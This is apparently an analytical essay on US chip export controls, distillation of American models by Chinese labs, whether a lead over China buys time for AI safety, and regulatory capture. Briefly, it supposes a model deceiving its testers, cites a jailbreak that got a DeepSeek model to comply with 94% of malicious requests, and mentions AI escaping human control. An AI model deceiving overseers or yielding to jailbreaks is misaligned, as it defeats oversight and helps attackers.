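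Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American labs' better safeguards against distillation, and said that the new limits on compute could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match models about three or four times its size because of a new design.

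These sources are anonymous, and a lab that expects a disappointing release has a reason to blame the US government. The Moonshot figure is also a forecast for a complete loss of overseas compute. The November rule may not cause that, since operators can apply for licences and smaller rentals remain legal. But Moonshot gains little from telling customers that its next model will be late, so the reports deserve some weight.

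Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that the gap with American AI may actually be widening. Huawei has been more optimistic. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports its 2025 claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Huawei sells the chips that would replace Nvidia's, and its chip shortage a year later makes the claim hard to accept.

### The missing comparison

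Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3's release as having reset the AI race overnight. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These results don't show that the chip controls have failed, because without them the gap could have been even smaller, or American labs could have been behind.

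The American lead is weak evidence that restrictions slow Chinese developers. American labs also have more money, and they developed much of the basic technology themselves. Developers that face no chip controls lag too. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's chips freely, yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 scored by DeepSeek's R1 from four months earlier. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, is also further behind the frontier than the Chinese model Kimi.

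The effect of the restrictions depends on how far behind Chinese models would be without them, which nobody can observe. Comparing the lag before and after the controls began would help a little, but the first chip controls date from October 2022 and Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it doesn't cover the period before the controls.

The controls also work slowly. Chips last for years, and Chinese labs kept training on hardware that was legal to buy before BIS tightened the rules, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. A short lag in 2025 is therefore better evidence of the effect of the early, leaky controls than of the current ones.

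Under the growth formula, if restrictions cut a developer's compute by a factor c, they lengthen its lag by ln c / (ln g + ln h). With the same growth rates as before, halving its compute would add less than four months, and cutting it to a third would add about six. The real effect could be smaller, since the formula has overestimated the lags so far. The number missing from this calculation is how much compute Chinese labs would have bought without the controls, which depends on their finances and on what their own government would have allowed.

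Changes in the lag between Chinese and American models might eventually provide better evidence. If compute matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, the lag should grow as American data centres pull further ahead. It seems to have shrunk in 2026, which counts against a strong version of their argument, though distillation and rented chips may have made up for the widening gap in hardware.

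The effect of the November rule will be hard to isolate because Anthropic tightened its safeguards against distillation at about the same time. Either restriction could explain Zhipu's delay, and either could be the cause if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027.

### Whether the controls help China's chip industry

Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that the controls give Huawei a protected market. When Nvidia can't sell, Chinese companies have to buy domestic chips, and Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips. The market is large. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in one quarter of 2025, and its total H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, according to Geopolitechs. DeepSeek's planned cluster and the use of domestic chips for live traffic fit this argument.

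China's chip industry would be expected to grow even without export controls. China was trying to build its own chip industry years before the AI boom, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes, and demand for AI chips has risen everywhere. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, finds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. These findings show that the industry has grown, but not how much of that growth the controls caused.

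American controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory limit what it can make. Huawei's factories are limited to processes several years behind the best. The company hopes to compensate by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030. Somala and Bye conclude that the controls constrain Huawei's most important ways of expanding and that it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

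Supply currently seems to limit Huawei's chip sales more than demand does. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand won't let it make many more next year. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 would then mostly add to China's compute in the short run rather than replace Huawei's chips. That weakens the argument that selling American chips limits Huawei's growth.

The argument is stronger over a longer period, particularly for software. The controls give Chinese labs a reason to spend months getting their programs to run well on Huawei's chips, which they would have little reason to do if they had plenty of Nvidia's. In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve users on Huawei's Ascend chips, and other Chinese developers can build on that work even if Nvidia's chips become easy to buy again.

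## The argument that a longer lead makes people safer

Slowing Chinese developers protects people only if somebody uses the extra time to make them safer, and supporters of the restrictions often don't explain how that would happen. Helen Toner told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the chip controls. She thinks this is partly because American politicians could agree on hurting China without settling what they wanted to achieve.

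The fullest case for restriction comes from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It rests on five premises:

1. Frontier models can do grave harm in the hands of hostile states, or of users who have no safeguards to get past.
2. Restrictions delay the arrival of these capabilities in such hands.
3. The delay is long enough to be useful.
4. Governments and labs will use it for defence, safety work or agreements.
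5. The costs are smaller than the gains.

### The two scenarios

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have enough chips. If China did too, he thought it might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses of AI. If China did not, he expected that only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while, and that they might make their lead last by using AI to help build better AI. He said the goal was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

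Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, argues that an American lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if Washington closes the gaps in the chip controls and stops unauthorised distillation. China would then wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American labs reach in 2028. In the paper's other scenario, Washington does nothing and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

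Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and help for American AI exports. None of these measures would require American labs to spend any of the lead on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own models safe. He admitted that this plan might be futile.

### Who could do harm, and how soon

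Supporters of the controls worry that China might come to have the best models in the world. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help a novice make smallpox, even if better ones exist. Toner calls the first concern a frontier target and the second a fixed-capability target. Chip controls can help with a frontier target, since few organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips. They are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, and the amount of hardware needed for any fixed capability keeps falling.

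As examples of the danger from states, Anthropic cites automated surveillance in Xinjiang and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It adds that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find and combine software flaws on its own.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He accuses Anthropic of being more confident in its opinions than the facts support, and questions seven of its assumptions. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He compares this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. He grants the Mythos example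 some validity because Chinese rules may require labs to report software flaws to the state, though the rules are vague about who must report what.

Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding's best objection is that the general-purpose technologies he studied, more than ten of them, spread through economies and armies much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding adds that China is a slow adopter, with businesses that use cloud computing at half the American rate. China could therefore match American models and still get less military and economic power from its own.

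This history is probably a good guide to logistics and drones, which require new equipment and retrained people, but it is a worse guide to hacking. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of those bugs just as fast.

On weak safeguards, Anthropic cites a 2025 government test of a DeepSeek model. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. Toner opposes long-term efforts to stop the spread of AI, but she agrees that advanced models could help attackers kill thousands or millions of people.

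A lead protects people only from those who are behind. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. That concern applies to the American government and American companies too, however far ahead of China they are.

### Whether copying keeps followers behind

Restrictions probably delay Chinese labs somewhat, though the measured lags are months, not years. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding China up, because scarcity pushes its engineers to use compute more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute, since researchers must run experiments. Both effects can exist, but it would be surprising if Chinese labs did better overall with fewer chips.

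Later evidence has weakened one part of Amodei's case. In January 2025 he argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle with a hundred billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of that year. The controls haven't kept China from getting millions of chips, though they may still keep any single Chinese lab from getting that many.

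Kevin Xu, the investor who writes Interconnected, suggests that allowing some distillation may be a good way to keep a competitor behind. He argues that a student model can't become more capable than its teacher. A lab that relies on Claude's answers has to wait for each new Claude model, and it has less reason to pay for its own training data. If Anthropic cuts the lab off, the lab has to build up its own supply of data and becomes more independent.

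Xu then takes back much of this. He says that people still build the models and that hardworking students do overtake their teachers. A lab can also improve a distilled model with its own reinforcement learning, so the teacher model's ability isn't a firm limit. The argument therefore depends on whether copying displaces a lab's own research, and there is evidence that it doesn't. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and calls Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating AI agents homegrown. He wants sanctions on labs that commit large-scale fraud but expects stopping their campaigns to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

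Even the temporary setback that Xu expects from a cutoff would suit Anthropic, if the next two years are as decisive as it believes.

### How long is long enough

Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but it cites a study that estimates stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. With the same assumed growth rates as before, the growth formula turns that gap into a lag of 12 to 13 months, or about 26 months if both sides' compute stayed fixed. A lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore plausible under the formula, but the formula has overestimated the lags so far. Chinese labs that Epoch AI puts at a roughly tenfold compute disadvantage have mostly trailed by four to eight months, though the comparison is loose because the study compares countries and Epoch AI compares labs. To get the lead it hopes for, Anthropic needs both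 the measures against distillation and those against smuggling to work.

Whether such a lead is long enough depends on when the most important capabilities arrive. Ding says he has been hearing that human-level AI is two years away since he entered the field in 2017. He argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the controls mostly give China time and a reason to build its own chip industry. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but called this almost irrelevant because he expects the critical period to end by 2030. They disagree more about AI timelines than about Chinese chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* also ties the case for looser chip controls to the timeline.

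AI has improved too fast for Ding's joke about timelines to be very persuasive. Amodei notes that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Ding's point about adoption is stronger. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output. Larger organisations will have more to reorganise before they can work this way.

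But slow adoption is also a problem for defenders. If power companies and hospitals take ten years to adopt a new technology, they won't finish securing their systems during an 18-month lead.

### A leader with rivals close behind at home

Suppose an American lab has a secure lead of 18 months over every Chinese developer, while its American rivals are three months behind. Its researchers suspect that their newest model is deceiving its testers, and they want six months to investigate before they build a stronger one.

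If the lab stops alone, its rivals catch up after three months and are three months ahead by the end. The longest it can pause without falling behind is

usable time = min(lead at home, lead abroad) = min(3, 18) = 3 months

Suppose that without restrictions the lead over China would have been only six months. This lab would still be three months ahead of its nearest American rival, so the restrictions haven't given it any extra time to pause alone. If all the American labs pause together, however, the restrictions have raised the usable time from six months to 18. Amodei proposed using six months of a two-year lead. Even that share of an 18-month lead would be four and a half months, which is longer than the lab could pause alone without losing its lead.

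The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not require a pause in this situation. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and with rivals three months behind, there would be no such evidence. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic also promises to match those measures, delaying if necessary. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

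Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's older commitment to pause whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The concern is reasonable, since a careful lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it applies to American competitors as much as to Chinese ones, and chip controls on China do not restrain the American ones.

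Amodei has given two answers to this problem. In one, at Davos in January 2026, he said that if America stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be "between me and Demis" (Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind), and that he was very confident the two of them could work it out. The World Economic Forum published the discussion, in which Hassabis also said he would prefer a slower pace. But OpenAI, Meta and xAI compete with them as well, and any of the three could profit by not slowing down.

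Amodei's better answer is legislation, because one law can bind all the American labs. He thinks opponents of such laws are right to warn that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, but a secure lead would remove that objection. In a January 2026 essay, quoted on Glenn Lockwood's website, he calls laws "the only solution" to a commercial race that makes it increasingly hard for labs to focus on controlling their models. His later essay proposes mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

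A lead over China could therefore give American labs time for safety work if Congress passed such a law. Without one, the labs would probably use most of that time to compete with each other. The federal testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary.

### Whether a lead slows the race or speeds it up

Critics say that pursuing a lead intensifies the race it is supposed to calm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes an American policy of helping American companies towards human-level AI while slowing China down. A government that wants to be ahead has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly.

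*2028* describes a good scenario in which the American lead is 12 to 24 months "and growing". But a country that uses six months of its lead for safety work shortens that lead, unless its rivals stop too. If politicians treat any loss of lead as a defeat, they will never think the lead is large enough to use for safety work.

Amodei replies that an even race would be worse. He told ChinaTalk that if two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward, and neither could risk being careful. Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. When each team knows only its own ability, adding teams reduces safety at low levels of capability but improves it at higher ones. That is a reason to doubt any simple rule about competition, though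 the number of teams is not the same as the distance between them.

Restrictions may also make China race harder. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) predicts that the campaign against distillation will force developers to speed up their own basic innovation. Fudan, a Chinese university, has a stake in the dispute, but Xu expects much the same. However, China had been funding its own chip industry for years before the controls began, so the controls can't be the only cause of the race.

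### Using the time for defence

Defenders can use a lead without anyone pausing development. Toner wants governments to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to train the operators of power grids and water systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Defenders could also use the best models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Toner values the months during which developers keep their newest models private, and she favours limited measures to lengthen that period. But she objects to any plan that tries to keep a fixed capability from everyone permanently. As the capability requires less hardware, such a plan would need ever more surveillance and would still fail. She also warns that adaptation may not be enough if AI advances very quickly, and that it offers much less protection against AI systems that escape human control.

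The Firefox repairs are the best evidence that somebody will use the time. But Firefox may be an easy case, because it has a professional security team and can send out updates automatically. A water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment would need much longer.

Close American rivals also affect how much time defenders have. In the thought experiment, defenders have 18 months before a Chinese lab can match the leader's model. But if an American rival publishes the weights of a comparable model after three months, attackers everywhere can get it then. Companies that want more time for defence therefore need either some agreement about how all the leading American labs release their models or a law that covers those labs.

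### Agreements with China

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it influence. Ding replies that tougher chip controls will undermine cooperation, though he acknowledges that they might still be worth imposing.

His concern is partly technical. An agreement to limit large training runs would need a way to check what each side's data centres were doing. Researchers are studying built-in chip features that could report how a chip is used, and Toner thinks these could be promising for verifying agreements between the two countries. If the controls push Chinese labs onto Huawei's chips, such features in American chips won't help, and both sides will have to agree on new ones that Huawei is willing to build in.

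A country that is behind may also refuse an agreement that would keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that a large lead makes agreement easier.

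Amodei doesn't expect much from agreements with China. He told ChinaTalk that they might make things 10% safer, and that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to stop. He understood that American officials had raised AI safety with China and found little interest. If he is right, there was little cooperation for the controls to put at risk.

Unofficial contact between American and Chinese experts has continued so far through a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of both delegations explore whether their governments could work together against misuse of AI by such actors. Both governments have reason to fear terrorists using AI, so they may agree on this more easily than on limits to their own models.

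### Costs to allies and poorer countries

The order of June 12, which cut every foreigner off from Anthropic's newest models, is the clearest case of restrictions hurting allies. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected, and reports that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes European and Canadian leaders' fear that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. The order lasted 18 days, but in October *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) was still describing its effect on Europe's desire for its own AI.

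Anthropic didn't ask for this order and objected to it, but the episode still hurts Amodei's plan for democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Governments will be slower to rely on American AI if Washington can switch it off in one evening.

In the bad scenario of *2028*, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the developing world, offering second-tier models that are cheap and effective. Anthropic counts this as a loss because it would give Beijing influence over those markets, but it would also give a small company in Nairobi affordable AI. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million output tokens, according to Fudan University, while Claude's mid-range model cost about $15 in early 2026. The same budget buys more than four times as much text from DeepSeek, though of lower quality. If the restrictions work as intended, Chinese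 models will get worse or cost more to run, and customers in poor countries will bear part of the burden.

Amodei answers that the coalition could bring the benefits of AI to developing countries, for instance by coordinating the approval of new medicines. But he also wants staying outside the coalition to become less and less attractive, and a government that trades with both powers may not want to choose. People in these countries would also gain from the restrictions if a delay kept hackers out of their hospitals. Anthropic doesn't estimate whether that gain would be larger than the loss.

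### From chips to API access

The case for chip controls doesn't automatically justify limits on who may use a model through an API, because only some of its premises apply to those limits.

| Premise | Chip controls | Limits on API access |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Strong for states, weak for small groups | Carries over to both |
| Delay | Slows every later model a lab trains | Carries over in part: blocks use of one company's model and hinders distillation |
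| Long enough | Perhaps a year or more if enforcement improves | Mostly doesn't: an open-weight model may match it within months |
| Time put to use | Needs common rules for American labs | Carries over if defenders get access first, but not if a ban shuts them out |
| Costs below gains | Costs fall mainly on chipmakers, Chinese labs and their customers | Doesn't carry over to broad bans, which hit ordinary users everywhere |

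Gated release is better justified than a ban on whole countries. It gives selected defenders a head start, and a few months can be enough to repair widely used software. A ban on foreigners gives American defenders the same head start but leaves hospitals and banks in friendly countries exposed.

API access is also easier to take back than chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he worried less about Chinese companies renting chips in American-run data centres than owning them, because the provider can end a rental at once, while an owner can keep training new models. An API provider can likewise wait for signs of misuse and then close the account, which weakens the case for excluding millions of people in advance. Distillation is the exception, because closing an account doesn't recover the answers a rival has already collected.

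## How access restrictions can profit the labs that ask for them

A rule that delays a Chinese lab weakens a competitor of the American labs, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Critics often call such rules regulatory capture, and some may be, but a company can also profit from a rule that serves the public. Companies can also harm their competitors without government help.

### Capture and its lookalikes

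The modern idea of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on oil imports, which the government justified as a way to secure supplies in case of war. The quota cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler thought the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners wanted the quota rather than cash because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refinery. He added that if national defence had been the real goal, a tariff would have achieved it more cheaply.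 The same test is useful for chip controls. If a less costly measure would protect security equally well, the choice of the costlier one needs another explanation.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can profit by making its competitors' products more expensive, with or without the government's involvement. The firm might persuade suppliers not to sell to them, or get a mandatory product standard that it already meets. It gains at once, even if all its competitors stay in business, whereas a firm that sells below cost to ruin its competitors loses money now and can only hope to earn it back later.

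*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how such rules win support. Baptists wanted bars and liquor stores to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their legal competitors for a day. They didn't need to conspire. In AI, both motives can exist inside one company, with researchers who fear a catastrophe and shareholders who want fewer competitors.

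The labs' interests may also simply coincide with the public's. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring one in every home, and the law may still save lives. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warn that scholars have often found a correlation between regulators' decisions and an industry's wishes without ruling out such a coincidence.

### What a rival's higher price is worth

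Suppose a rival sells access to its model for $2 per million tokens, and customers value the better quality of the incumbent's model at $5. The incumbent can then charge up to

$2 + $5 = $7

before customers switch. Now a rule raises the rival's costs and lifts its price to $6. The incumbent can charge up to

$6 + $5 = $11

although its own model is no better than before. If the rule also costs the incumbent $1 per million tokens, it is still $3 ahead.

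The $4 increase is a maximum. A customer who thinks the incumbent's model is worth $9 won't pay $11 for it. If a second American lab sells a model of the same quality for $8, the incumbent can't charge more than that, so its gain shrinks to $1. Close competition among American labs therefore limits what any of them can earn from a restriction on Chinese labs.

Salop and Scheffman give a more general condition, for a dominant firm that faces many small rivals. Raising their costs is profitable if

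ΔMC / (1 + ε / (ε_s × (1 − s))) > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. The dominant firm's market share is s, while ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. The left side is the price increase the dominant firm can get without selling less. If customers buy the same amount at any price, ε is zero and the price rises by the whole increase in the rivals' costs, as in the example. If ε and ε_s are equal and the dominant firm has half the market, the price rises by only a third as much, or $1.33 instead of $4.

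### Where the gains come from

Chip controls make compute more expensive for Chinese labs, which have to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use domestic ones. This affects the price of open-weight models less than one might expect, because once Moonshot has published a model's weights, an American cloud company can run it in Texas on chips that export controls don't affect. American labs gain mainly if the next Chinese model arrives later or is worse. In the example, that would increase the $5 customers pay for quality but not the rival's $2 price.

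The controls also leave more chips for American buyers. The three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' export scenario would exceed OpenAI's estimated total compute, so keeping even some of them at home could shorten the wait for chips. But Nvidia can order fewer chips if it has fewer customers. Any American company can also buy the chips that remain, including the incumbents' closest competitors, so this gain resembles the cash subsidy that Stigler's refiners didn't want to share.

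An incumbent might gain more from a rule that removed cheap open-weight models from the American market. Stigler observed that butter producers want to suppress margarine, and he described how railways fought trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Rules short of a ban could also restrict open-weight models. Lambert, in Interconnects, worries about rules that leave users of Chinese models in legal doubt or demand paperwork that small contributors can't manage. He thinks building a replacement for these models would take at least six months, during which many researchers would move to closed platforms. American open-model developers might also gain, since the Chinese models are their strongest competitors, though some of these developers train on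 the Chinese models' outputs.

Labs would gain in another way if the law treated a model's answers as their property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, goes through the existing kinds of intellectual property and finds that none fits well:

- Copyright requires human authorship, and someone who collects a model's answers doesn't copy its software.
- Patents protect inventions, and distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented one.
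- Trade secrets have to be secret, and any customer can see ordinary answers.

Sokhansanj thinks using false accounts may break computer-crime law, particularly when a lab has already cut the user off. But he opposes a new legal right over models' answers, partly because the labs built their models from other people's writing, published research and open-source software. Such a right would let the labs stop others from learning from their models, even as they continued to learn from everyone else's work.

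Compliance costs can favour incumbents even when a rule is worthwhile. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 as examples. In both cases, large firms could handle the costs much better than small ones, and many small banks disappeared. If every AI provider had to spend $10 million a year checking who owns its customers, the cost would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab with sales of $10 billion and 50% for a startup with sales of $20 million.

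Most of the early theory about raising rivals' costs dealt with costs that grow with each unit sold, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost like the $10 million may not change what a startup charges, but it can prevent the startup from forming or surviving. However, lawmakers can exempt small companies, and the political process often favours such companies. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%.

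The last possible gain is a stronger pitch to investors. An article in Lawfare points out that high valuations need high growth and eventually high profits. Those profits look safer if the cheapest competitors might lose their chips or their American customers, and calling a model too dangerous for general sale also makes it sound very capable. This gain is the most speculative, and investors might just as well worry that a government could shut down a product it considers dangerous.

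### Terms that forbid competing models

Labs can restrict what customers do with their models' answers by contract, without a new law. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, forbid using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. OpenAI's narrower clause covers using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI.

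These clauses restrict what customers may build, wherever they are. Two founders in Boston who openly train a competing model on Claude's answers break Anthropic's terms just as a lab in Hangzhou does. The clauses add little against the Hangzhou lab, which Anthropic's country and ownership rules already exclude. They matter more for customers Anthropic is willing to serve, whom an American court can also reach much more easily.

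The labs also have a growing number of potential competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how the labs are moving into applications, where they will compete with software companies that depend on their models. A startup that sold legal software built on Claude might become a competitor without changing its product. A lab could give such a company worse service or none, and Brookings thinks American antitrust law is unlikely to prevent it.

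Academics have a different problem. They often have to guess whether a company would consider their work acceptable under its terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found large differences in how strict and specific they were. Lambert gives an example involving distillation, in which a team uses GPT's answers to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, then trains a new language model on that text. It isn't obvious whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

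Lambert says the labs have mostly not enforced these clauses, and he knows of only one prominent case before the recent Chinese ones in which corporate accounts were restricted. Courts might not enforce them either. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, expect courts to be even less likely to enforce clauses against competition than clauses against harmful use. *Shadow Derivatives* argues that judges should hesitate when a contract gives a company control over learning that copyright law deliberately leaves free.

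A cautious university lawyer may tell researchers to obey a clause even if the lab doesn't enforce it. A lab can also ignore a small startup for years and then enforce the clause when the startup becomes a serious competitor. Henderson and Lemley admit that weakening the terms would leave labs with fewer tools against misuse, but they would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid.

### What the labs can lose

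Restrictions also make the incumbent lose customers. Suppose the incumbent in the price example starts with 100 customers, each buying a million tokens, and that each customer costs $3 to serve.

| Situation | Price | Profit per customer | Customers | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | $7 | $4 | 100 | $400 |
| After the rule, nobody lost | $11 | $8 | 100 | $800 |
| After the rule, half lost | $11 | $8 | 50 | $400 |
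| After the rule, American rival at $8, a fifth lost | $8 | $5 | 80 | $400 |

The incumbent can lose up to half its customers and still profit from an access restriction if it has no close American rival, but only a fifth if it has one. A lab that never sold much in China gives up little by supporting restrictions on Chinese customers. A chipmaker with large sales there loses those customers and may not be able to charge its other customers more, so it has good commercial reasons to oppose the same restrictions.

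Retaliation could add to the losses. A government whose companies can't buy American AI may tell them to avoid other American products too, and customers in friendly countries may look for suppliers that Washington can't block from serving them.

A rule that companies wanted may also restrict them later. Yandle notes that regulated businesses can end up "hamstrung by the very rules that protected them" when technology changes. AT&T had a protected telephone monopoly, but regulation kept it out of newer fields that its inventions had helped create and that came to offer more growth than telephones.

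Stigler lists other drawbacks of asking the state for help. Official procedures are slow, and powerful outsiders gain a say in how the industry runs. For the labs, these outsiders include Commerce Department officials, who used export law against Anthropic itself in June 2026. Labs also give the government a reason to control them when they persuade it that frontier models are dangerous enough to control.

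### What would establish capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, a critic should

1. give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
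3. show that the industry acted to bring this about, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

By this standard, showing that a lab had a motive or made a profit isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because it would come to share the railways' views. The letter shows only what Olney expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. An email in which a lab executive looked forward to higher profits from chip controls would likewise show only what the executive expected.

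For export controls, the first requirement is the hardest to meet, because people disagree about what the controls are for. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. A critic could then ask whether a particular rule serves national security, as the export-control law intends, or mainly shelters American companies. For the third requirement, a lab that began lobbying after the first chip controls were issued in October 2022 can't have caused them, though it may have shaped later rules.

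Reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI include the speed of change, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and officials' dependence on those companies for expertise (*Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It also predicts pressure from other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

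Most research on AI companies' influence has found more concern about weak rules than about strict ones. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews in early 2024 with 17 policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, but most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Influence over which issues get attention came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. The interviews predate most of the current restrictions, so they provide little evidence about them.

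*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 cases that fitted patterns of regulatory capture in 100 articles about AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The most common involved either claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" or disputed readings of existing laws. But fitting a pattern doesn't prove that a company changed a policy.

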